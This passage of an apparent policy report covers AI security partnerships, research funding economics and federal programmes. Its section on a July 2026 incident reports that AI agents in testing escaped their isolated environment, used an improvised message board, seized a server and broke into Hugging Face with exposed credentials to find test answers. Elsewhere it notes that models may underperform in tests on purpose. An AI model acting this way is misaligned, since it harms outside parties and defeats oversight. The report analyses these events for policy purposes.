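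Some of the design work is already happening outside government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, has brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and the national security field to write a standard for SL5. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a national "sprint" to reach SL5.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

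| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test can continue | – |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over a software server. They shut it down, warn its developer and resume testing on 7 July | – |
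| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again and find exposed Hugging Face credentials. Staff do not notice | – |
| 11–13 July | Staff still do not notice | Agents break into its production systems |
| 16 July | Learns of an intrusion at Hugging Face around this time | Announces that it has contained an attack by AI agents and told law enforcement. It does not know whose agents they were |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | – |
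| 19 July | Receives a new alert about its own systems but sees no connection | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | Has already replaced two of the credentials, and has the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | – |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, gives the correct interval, but OpenAI says that for most of that time it did not know it had anything to tell. It says it informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The more serious failure came earlier, when OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

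OpenAI chose the outsiders who examined its side of the incident. It hired the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that study risks from advanced AI, to assess how the agents behaved (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates exclude the warnings in May and June, as well as 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face worked with its own forensic specialists. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

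Faster sharing could have helped most between 17 and 20 July. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server's name when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, the companies might have connected the two cases three days sooner with a single question. OpenAI could then have stopped the tests before the agents got into its cloud systems on 19 July.

An arrangement made in advance would also have helped Hugging Face to investigate. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to less restricted models only after the incident.

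Sharing information would probably not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI could not warn others about a danger that its own managers had not recognized, and it already had enough information in May and June to justify stopping the tests. On 6 July it reported a security flaw to the software's developer, as advocates of sharing recommend. Two days later the agents got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

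With a shared record of near misses, OpenAI's on-call staff might have known on 27 June of a similar case and taken the alert more seriously. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's statement that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company benefits from openness because its business depends on people sharing models, but the sequence of events supports his view on detecting and investigating incidents. The evidence suggests that preventing this one depended mostly on better discipline inside OpenAI.

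### AI Forge

The federal programme closest to a three-way partnership is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026 with CAISI as a partner. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for such a programme a year earlier. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for university teams, explains why the agencies think they need the programme. Military and intelligence agencies want AI that works in life-or-death situations, connects safely to old equipment and passes strict certification. Companies have little commercial reason to prioritise these problems, and universities lack the models and computing power to work on them at full scale.

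The guide sets out 15 research challenges in three groups.

| Area | Research challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: understanding why AI systems behave as they do | Find the internal causes of a model's decisions; trace failures that build up over many steps; automate explanations and check that they are true; follow an agent's goals, plans and memory; judge scientific work by AI that exceeds human expertise |
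| Control: keeping AI systems to what their operators intend | Build models that know when they are unsure and ask for help; record where each part of a system came from, including code written by AI; build secure enclosures for agents; correct agents while they are running; design tests that predict behaviour in real use |
| Adversarial robustness: withstanding deliberate attack | Tolerate corrupted training data; defend against attackers that learn and adapt; keep groups of agents working when an attacker controls some of them; protect systems that go on learning after release; agree on credible measures of robustness |

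Several of these match what went wrong at OpenAI a few weeks later, when its agents got out of an enclosure, communicated in ways that staff had not planned for, and kept going because nothing corrected them in time. This also weakens part of the case for AI Forge, because after July every frontier company had a strong commercial reason to build better enclosures. Public money may add less there than on problems such as keeping an agent from leaking data between classified networks.

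Each sector has a distinct role. Companies will supply advanced models, computing power and expertise. University researchers will lead fast-paced projects, and AI officials from defence and intelligence agencies will help choose problems that matter for their work. NSF announced that a nonprofit would run the forum where the three meet, and that the forum would fund, manage and guide the projects.

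Universities had less say over the agenda. DARPA's list of participants in the January 2026 workshop that agreed on the challenges names eight frontier companies, AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials, but no universities. The agenda reflects the participants' priorities in places. For example, the guide assumes that the military benefits of systems that keep learning after release outweigh the risks. It calls for research on making these systems secure, so academics who doubt that assumption would need to seek funding elsewhere.

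In their June documents, DARPA and NSF did not give a funding amount for the programme, name the nonprofit, or specify how much computing power companies would provide. Universities had until 22 June to describe what they could contribute, and NSF expected the forum to open during the summer. DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, so the first revision is due around December 2026. The documents describe a plan with wide participation, but evidence that it works would have to come from signed awards, the computing time teams actually receive and, eventually, their results.

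### The trade associations' letter and the closed council

AI Forge is about research, but many businesses are more concerned about sharing warnings and preparing for attacks that use AI. On 14 May 2026, ten trade associations sent the government 12 requests in the *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (American Fintech Council, 2026). Their members include banks, software companies, chemical distributors and health care firms.

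The associations asked for a national assessment of AI security risks, more investment in the public catalogue of software flaws, and joint testing of advanced models by developers, agencies and infrastructure operators. They also wanted the government to bring back the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum where companies that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services could meet officials until the government closed it in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Trade Groups Urge Faster Federal Action to Address AI-Driven Cyber Risks* reports that the Department of Homeland Security was completing a replacement in early 2026 but had released few details.

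The department introduced a programme called ANCHOR-CI in July, two months after the letter. It lets CISA call meetings quickly when a new threat appears, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that it was not yet clear whether the programme would improve on the old arrangements. For about a year, the government had no full replacement for its main forum with infrastructure companies, while AI models were getting much better at finding security flaws.

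In the letter, the associations ask for cooperation without new obligations on AI developers. They want testing and engagement to be voluntary, and they want fewer and simpler rules on reporting cyber incidents. Their concern about duplicate reporting is reasonable, because a bank that must describe one attack to several agencies on different forms has less time to stop it. But if the government cuts reporting rules without creating a single good report to replace them, it will learn less about attacks just when the associations want it to share more.

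The letter's lists of partners do not include universities. A month before the letter, *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposed joint testing sites and shared threat information, and universities are not prominent in that proposal either. A partnership between companies and agencies may be enough to defend existing computer networks. The case for including universities is stronger when the problem is scientific, such as working out why a model cheats.

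### Objections and replies

Companies that help run a partnership may gain influence over the people meant to oversee them. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood examined, and frontier companies helped set AI Forge's agenda. In October 2026 the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let companies create their own body to set safety and security standards.

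Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, perhaps through a joint board of government and industry, to keep either side from dominating. A board on which companies hold half the seats would be a weak check on those companies. It would help more if someone other than the company under review chose the investigators and the period they studied. Regulation without partnership is also open to capture. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to see more of what AI companies do, but they warn against a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies.

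Secrecy could also limit what universities contribute. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and security clearances generally go only to US citizens, while many graduate students in machine learning come from abroad. Still, much of the research does not need to be secret. Officials have to protect what they know about a foreign spy, but they can publish a method for confining AI agents, and DARPA released all 15 of its challenges to the public. Company secrets may be a harder problem. NSF is offering researchers access to frontier models, but its announcement does not specify whether they may publish the faults they find. If companies can block publication, the programme will lose much of the benefit of involving academics.

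Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, makes some companies nervous about sharing information with each other. Two AI companies that agreed to delay a product could break the law, and their lawyers may worry that a discussion of safety problems will look like the start of such an agreement. Congress addressed a similar worry in a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which included an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange technical signs of an attack. The law lapsed in 2025, and in May 2026 the trade associations were asking Congress to renew it.

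Renewing the 2015 law would not be enough, because it was written for attacks by outsiders and may not cover a report that a company's own model misbehaved in a test. Gekker and colleagues suggest clear limits on what companies may discuss, legal protection for reports made in good faith, and a dedicated centre like the ones banks and energy companies use to exchange warnings. The limits should be workable, because a company can describe how an agent escaped without mentioning prices or release dates.

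Agencies may also quarrel over which of them should lead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside the 16 existing sectors such as energy and finance, with CISA in charge. CyberScoop reports that designation would give companies access to free help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy. The intelligence director's new task force is another contender. CISA has also lost many staff, and the administration proposed cutting a further $707 million. As of May, Congress had resisted that cut, according to Security Boulevard.

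The government could do some of this work without settling the dispute. CISA's director can use ANCHOR-CI to add individual companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to an existing sector. Designation would not guarantee good coordination either. Kolasky described the current sectors as "all over the place". But an agreed lead agency would help in an emergency. On 16 July, one with the right contacts could have called each frontier company and asked whether any of its test agents had reached the internet.

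Some critics would rather put clear duties on companies than build partnerships. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The existing rules looked weak. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official told a hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research organization, found it far from clear whether state reporting laws covered the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

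Binding standards would fix some problems that voluntary partnership does not. A company can quietly stop cooperating with a voluntary programme, especially when it has bad news to report. RAND reviewed security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that the bodies behind them acted because they thought market forces alone were not enough. Some of those bodies were federal agencies and others were industry groups, so binding standards and cooperation can coexist.

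How much a reporting duty helps depends on what companies must report and when. Applying SB 53's 15-day deadline to the July break-in would have changed little, since OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. A duty to report near misses within 15 days could have done more. A report on the 26 May warning would have been due by 10 June, a month before the intrusion, but a report on the 27 June alert would not have been due until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The June report would have helped only if the office receiving it had staff who could recognize the danger and the authority to make OpenAI stop the tests.

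## Would AI companies pay for enough security research without public money?

AI companies have good reasons to pay for some security research. Customers avoid unreliable products, and a company whose model is stolen loses a large investment. Companies have less reason to pay for research that mostly helps competitors or protects people who never buy the product. Economic theory predicts that they will spend too little on such research, but the spending figures are too poor to show how large the shortfall is. Federal grants are only one remedy. The government could instead require companies to do the research, charge them for it, or add public money to what they contribute.

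### Why companies might pay too little

Research results are close to a public good, something many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. Suppose a company finds a reliable way to keep AI agents inside a test environment and publishes it. Every competitor can copy the method, and it still works just as well for the company. But the company paid the whole cost of the research and received only part of the benefit. The rest is a spillover, a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker.

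A company can capture more of the benefit of its security research by keeping the method secret. It then has a stronger reason to do the research, but fewer people gain from the result. Other security work, such as guarding a company's own data centre, does little for other companies.

Spillovers probably matter most for exploratory research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) contrasts this research with small improvements to existing training methods, which companies already make in large numbers. A search for AI designs with mathematically provable safety, for example, might fail nine times before it succeeds. One company would pay for all ten attempts, and its competitors could copy the successful design.

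Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial, error and reward, shows how far the benefits of research can spread. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) point out that NSF supported Andrew Barto's research on it. His work with Richard Sutton dates to the 1990s and is now central to all major AI systems. A company that had funded it would have waited decades for a return, most of which would have gone to others. But this is one success chosen with hindsight, and most of the paper's authors are academics in the field they want the government to fund.

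AI systems can also harm people who are not customers of the company that built them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on prevention than the harm justifies.

Competition adds pressure to release products early. As Bengio and colleagues note, a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. Trout accepts that competition improves everyday reliability, since the first company to stop its chatbot from inventing facts would have a large advantage. But customers cannot tell from daily use which model is less likely to contribute to a rare catastrophe, so a company attracts few customers by preventing one.

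Trout's evidence for neglect includes press reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling future superhuman systems. These examples fit the theory, but they don't show how much companies spent. A company that disbands a team can still move its members to similar work.

### When an agreement is enough

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $3 million to each of five AI companies and $20 million to everyone else. No company would pay for it alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $3 million. But the project is worth $15 million to the five together. If they agreed to pay $2 million each, they could fund it without public money, and each would come out $1 million ahead.

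The agreement is fragile because each company would gain most by being the only one to drop out. If one does, the other four can pay $2.5 million each and still come out $500,000 ahead, while the fifth gets $3 million of benefit without paying. If two drop out, the remaining three would each have to pay about $3.3 million, more than the project is worth to them, so it collapses. A nonprofit or government office could help by collecting pledges that bind only if all five sign.

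Now suppose the project costs $25 million. The companies would lose $10 million between them even if they cooperated perfectly. But the project is worth $35 million in total, so society would gain $10 million from it. It would happen only if someone else, such as the government or a donor, contributed at least $10 million, or if the law made the companies pay.

| Cost of the project | Who would gain by paying for it | What it needs |
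|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Any one company | Little, though each may wait for another to pay |
| $10 million | The five companies together | An agreement |
| $25 million | Society, but not the companies | Public money, a donation or a legal duty |
| $40 million | Nobody | It should not go ahead |

Some research gaps therefore need coordination, and others need money. The shared record of near misses that might have helped OpenAI's staff in June 2026 would cost little and be useful to every frontier company, so it probably needs an organizer and legal protection more than a large grant. Security Level 5 looks more like the $25 million project, if Gekker and colleagues are right that the country would get much of the benefit.

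For real projects, these values have to be estimated. A company knows more than officials about what a project is worth to it, and it has a reason to understate that value if it expects the government to cover the difference.

### A model in which competition helps safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model suggesting that competition does not always make companies careless. It considers one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The chatbot lowers a firm's costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

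In the model, the provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much to add to the provider's safety training, and finally the firms compete for customers. Only the firms lose money from accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

Tsoy measures investment by the amount of data used for safety training. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

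a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the firm's own safety data and n is the provider's. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how useful the provider's general data is for the firm's particular task. The cost of accidents is b when the total in the brackets is 1, and β sets how fast it falls as the total grows. The remaining costs are a.

Each firm adds data until a little more would cost as much as it saves. This gives a target for the total of

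(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data to the firm and A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs. Suppose β is 1 and bA/λ is 100. The target is then the square root of 100, which is 10. If the provider's data is worth 4 to the firm, the firm adds 6. If the provider's data is worth 7, the firm adds only 3, and the total is still 10. The total rises only if the provider supplies more than 10 by itself.

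Competition raises the firms' target because a firm with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so firms invest more than the amount that would maximize the industry's combined profit. With five firms, β of 1 and products that are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas put the firms' target about 53% above that amount.

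Even so, companies may invest too little. In the same example, the target is about 3% below the level that maximizes market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus consumers' gains from the products. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Stronger competition can reduce total investment in safety, because firms with thinner profits have less to gain from protecting them.

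The provider may also invest too little because it bargains with the firms one at a time and receives only part of the value that its safety work creates. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate bargaining does not produce that deal. As with the $10 million project, the companies could solve the problem if they could agree.

The effect of a subsidy in this model depends on who receives it. While the firms are still adding their own data, a modest subsidy to the provider does not change total safety, because the firms respond by buying less. A subsidy that halves the firms' price of data raises the target in the example from 10 to about 14. Once the provider supplies so much that the firms add nothing, it is the subsidy to the provider that raises the total. Tsoy adds that the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

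The model is not based on real-world data, and it covers ordinary errors such as toxic language and bad advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and any race to release a product first, and assumes that the firms are alike, that regulators enforce rules perfectly and that AI drives no firm out of business. The model gives a reason to expect companies to pay for research on everyday reliability, which agrees with Trout's view. It gives no reason to expect them to pay for research on preventing model theft or accidents too rare for customers to notice.

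### What specialists would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which problems in AI reliability and security most deserved more money. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in the field, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey covered 105 research areas, and respondents rated only areas they knew.

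Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score reflected how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score reflected how strongly they agreed that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied the two average scores to measure each area's promise, with a maximum of 25.

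The table shows the five highest-ranked areas, followed by four about protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. The number of people who gave each score is in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
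| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.1 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.7 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.6 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.7 |
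| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

Specialists thought that protecting models from theft was about as important as testing them for dangerous abilities, but they were far less confident that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years, and that government is well placed to pay for them. The low scores do not mean that the research is a bad investment, because a project that needs $200 million would score poorly on this scale even if it were worth $1 billion.

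The exact ranking means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. Two of the 15 areas that the survey team lists as most promising don't meet its own requirement of averaging at least 4 on both scores. About half of the respondents who described their jobs were academics, and people may favour the kind of research they do. That may also help explain why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

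The survey asked what more money could achieve but not whether companies would provide it anyway, which is a larger gap for testing the economic theory. An area could score 5 on both questions and be fully funded by industry a year later. The nearest thing to evidence of a shortfall is in the written comments, where five of the 31 respondents who gave priority to preparing for dangerous abilities wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle.

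O'Brien and colleagues also note that companies may prefer not to know whether their models perform badly on purpose in tests for dangerous abilities. A developer that finds abilities hidden this way may face stricter rules, so it has less reason to look for them, although Anthropic has published some work on the problem. Independent researchers do not have that conflict of interest.

Trout cites a broader survey of machine learning researchers, in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This view is much more common than the five comments suggest, but a researcher could want more safety research and still think that companies should pay for it.

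### How much each sector spends

A direct test would compare what companies, foundations and the government spend on AI security research with what the research is worth. There is not nearly enough data to make this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues call funding inadequate but give no total for any of the three sectors.

| Sector | Figures | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | No reliable total. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues | Shows what companies can afford, not what they spend on security |
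| Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave $25 million for tests of what AI agents can do. In 2025 it planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas | Covers one funder, mixes money paid with money planned, and is not an annual total |
| Federal government | No reliable total. The agencies gave no sum when they announced AI Forge | AI security has no budget line of its own, and projects sit in several agencies |

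The two philanthropic figures come from O'Brien and colleagues. Spread evenly, the $40 million would give each of the 21 areas about $1.9 million, less than a fifth of the amount the survey asked specialists to imagine. But some areas may have had other funders, and a small grant can fund a single experiment.

Company spending on security research is probably the most important missing figure and the hardest to get. Trout notes that safety work is difficult to separate from work on product quality. If an engineer stops a coding agent from deleting files, the company could record her salary as security research, product development or both. The government could require companies to report their spending under common definitions, but a company that wanted to look responsible would still have a reason to include borderline work.

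The leading AI companies can clearly afford more security research. A $10 million project would be about 3% of the cost of a $300 million model, and Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at the recent rate. The case for public money therefore has to depend on which security research these companies have reason to fund.

### Should taxpayers pay for research that helps rich companies?

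Many people object that grants would make taxpayers pay for research that wealthy companies should fund themselves. The $25 million project illustrates when they are right. It is worth $15 million to the five companies and $20 million to everyone else. The table is based on the assumption that "everyone else" and the taxpayers are the same people.

| Who pays the $25 million | Companies' net result | Everyone else's net result |
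|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers pay all of it | Gain $15 million | Lose $5 million |
| Taxpayers pay $10 million and companies $15 million | Break even | Gain $10 million |
| Companies pay all of it | Lose $10 million | Gain $20 million |

Society gains $10 million in every row, but with a full grant the companies gain $15 million and the public loses $5 million. If the public paid between $10 million and $20 million, neither side would be worse off than without the project. So the objection is a good reason to make companies contribute, but a weaker reason to spend no public money.

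Whether companies should pay for all of their security research depends partly on where the danger comes from. Governments do not usually pay a factory to stop polluting a river, and a company that releases a dangerous product has a similar duty to make it safe. But if a foreign intelligence service tries to steal a model, the company is a victim as well as a source of risk. Defence against foreign states is normally a job for government, and taxpayers already pay for it in other industries.

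Giving the grants to universities would answer part of the objection, though companies would still benefit from the published results. Taufer and colleagues argue that the government should not compete with private industry and should focus on problems that large companies cannot or will not take on. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what companies would do without the grants.

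### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when public money replaces money that a company would have spent anyway. If the government pays for the $10 million project just as the five companies are about to agree to share its cost, the country gets no extra research, and taxpayers pay the $10 million instead of the companies.

Partial crowding out is more likely. Suppose the government gives $10 million to research on secure environments for AI agents, and companies cut their own spending on it by $4 million in response. The grant then adds only $6 million of research, so each extra dollar of research costs taxpayers about $1.67. In Tsoy's model, a modest subsidy to the provider causes complete crowding out whenever the firms are still adding their own safety data.

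Public money can also displace research by raising wages. O'Brien and colleagues note that few people have the skills for this work. Companies already hire most of the newly trained ones. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. If the government and the companies compete for the same 100 specialists, more money may mostly buy higher salaries. Grants that train new researchers avoid this problem, but they take years to work.

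Public funding can also increase private spending, an effect economists call crowding in. For example, a public laboratory might develop a reliable test for hidden backdoors, and companies might then spend more on removing the backdoors the test detects.

Neither Tsoy nor Trout measures how much crowding out happens in AI security. An agency could measure it by funding a random selection of applications of similar quality, then comparing what funded and unfunded applicants spent from other sources over the next few years. Without such evidence, the safest grants are for work that companies have little reason to do, such as tests that might embarrass them or methods they could not keep to themselves. Grants for better containment of a company's own agents are riskier, because after the Hugging Face intrusion companies may pay for that work themselves.

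### Rules, liability and insurance

A security mandate makes companies pay, and it works best when regulators already know what to require. They can order a company to restrict access to model weights, but they cannot order it to discover why a model deceives its users. They could require it to spend a fixed share of its research budget on security, but the company might relabel existing projects as security research.

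In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard has an effect only if it exceeds what firms already do. If their target is 10, a rule that requires 8 changes nothing, while one that requires 15 raises safety to 15. A rule that is too strict cuts profits so far that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak rules could reduce investment in safety. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Since two reasonable models disagree about weak rules, a regulator should not be confident about their effects.

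Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives the company a reason to prevent it and leaves the choice of method to the people who know the system best. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will cause $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. The developer therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on prevention, even though preventing the accident would be worth up to $1 billion.

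Courts may also struggle to decide who is responsible. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm from AI is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users may all share the blame. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider does not change safety, because the provider passes the cost back to them through higher fees. Liability also does little about research spillovers, because a company that discovers a new protection lowers its own legal bills but gets nothing for lowering its competitors' bills.

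Compulsory insurance could deal with both the spillovers and the limited assets. Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents, but an insurer can counter this by inspecting companies, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout recommends that the law require frontier companies to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would pay for accidents at every member company, so it would gain from research that made all of them safer.

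A mutual insurer owned by the five companies in the example would have good reason to fund the $10 million project. It would fund the $25 million project only if it also had to pay for harm to outsiders. If the $20 million benefit to everyone else comes from preventing damage that the companies would have to pay for, the project would save the insurer up to $35 million. Insurance therefore works well for this purpose only if liability law is strong.

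Insurance against AI catastrophes would be hard to price because insurers have no past ones to learn from. Trout also doubts that insurers would pay for speculative new kinds of AI unrelated to their customers' existing products, and he calls public grants "essential" for research with large spillovers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, although he says it did not fund his paper. His support for grants is more persuasive because he does not claim that insurance alone would be enough.

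### Levies and matched funding

With an industry levy, the government charges every company and spends the money on research that helps them all, so no company can benefit while leaving the others to pay. In the example, charging each of the five companies $5 million would raise the full $25 million. A levy would be hard to justify for a project that mainly helped one company, and someone would still have to choose the projects well.

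A levy could also reward caution if safer companies paid less. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, in return for cover against disasters that no private insurer would accept. The fee would depend on the estimated risk. He contrasts this with the fees the government charged nuclear plants for similar cover, which were based on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running its plant more carefully.

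To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and the developers. It would pay more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, a method meant to reward honesty and effort. Developers would still be tempted to play down the danger, so officials could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. Even honest experts might be wrong about disasters that have never happened, and no payment method can correct that.

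Matched funding gives companies more say over which research goes ahead. In the simplest version, the government adds a dollar for every dollar a company contributes. The $25 million project would then need $12.5 million from the five companies, or $2.5 million each. That is less than the $3 million the project is worth to each company, so all five would gain if they agreed to contribute. But each would still be tempted to let the others pay.

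Trout's 2024 paper recommends spending the fees through quadratic matching, a method proposed by Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl that gives more weight to the number of contributors than to the size of their gifts. The formula is

total = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

and the government pays the difference between the total and what the contributors gave. With amounts in millions of dollars, five gifts of $1 million produce (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 25, so the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. One gift of $5 million produces (√5)² = 5, so the project gets $5 million and the government adds nothing. Private donors give $5 million in both cases, but broad support suggests that the research will help many companies, while a single donor may just want help with its own product.

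The formula also reduces the temptation to let others pay. When five companies give equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them raises the total by about five dollars, so each company keeps giving until an extra dollar of research is worth only 20 cents to it. At that point, an extra dollar of research is worth one dollar to the five companies combined, which equals its cost, so they fund the amount of research that is best for them as a group.

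The amount the formula funds may not be the best amount for the public, because the formula counts only the benefits to people who contribute. It ignores the $20 million that the example project is worth to everyone else. The public can also gain little after paying its share. If companies made five gifts of $1 million toward the $25 million project, taxpayers would spend the other $20 million on research worth $20 million to them, while the companies would gain $10 million. If the matching money came from a levy on the companies, as Trout proposes, taxpayers would keep their benefit.

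The larger weakness is collusion. Suppose two companies each have $2 million to spend on a project that benefits only that company. If each funds its own project, each project gets $2 million and the government pays nothing. If each instead splits its money equally between the two projects, each project gets $4 million, since (1 + 1)² = 4. The companies spend the same amount, but the government adds $4 million in total to projects that may have no wider value. A single company could gain even more by splitting $5 million equally among five donors it secretly controlled, which would bring its project $20 million of public money instead of none.

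Trout would fine companies for colluding in the risk survey and says the matching fund needs basic defences against collusion and fraud. Fake donors should be fairly easy to catch because officials know the few frontier companies. Secret deals between real companies would be harder to detect because such a small group can reach an agreement in a single meeting. Officials could reduce the match for companies that often support the same projects, but that would also penalize companies with a shared problem to solve.

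## Can federal programmes produce useful AI security research?

Federal programmes have produced useful AI security research, but no dependable defence for large AI models. Since 2019 they have paid for test methods, datasets and free tools, and for a competition whose entrants later found flaws in Android and Linux. The table compares four programmes. TrojAI and GARD dealt with attacks on AI models. The AI Cyber Challenge used AI to secure ordinary software rather than AI models. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants funded work on making AI systems safe, but excluded defence against attackers.

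| Programme | Dates | Money | Main result | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Announced 2019, final report January 2026 | No reliable total | Detectors worked on small models; removing hidden triggers remains unsolved | Public datasets and a test method |
| GARD (DARPA) | 2019 to fiscal 2024 | No reliable total; $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 | Free tools for testing defences | The Pentagon's AI office received some of the tools |
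| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA and ARPA-H) | 2023 to August 2025 | $29.5 million in prizes, plus $1.4 million for later work | AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 | 83 more flaws found in real software by March 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | Deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024; grants of up to four years | $20 million planned | 11 projects in the first round | Too early to judge |

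### TrojAI

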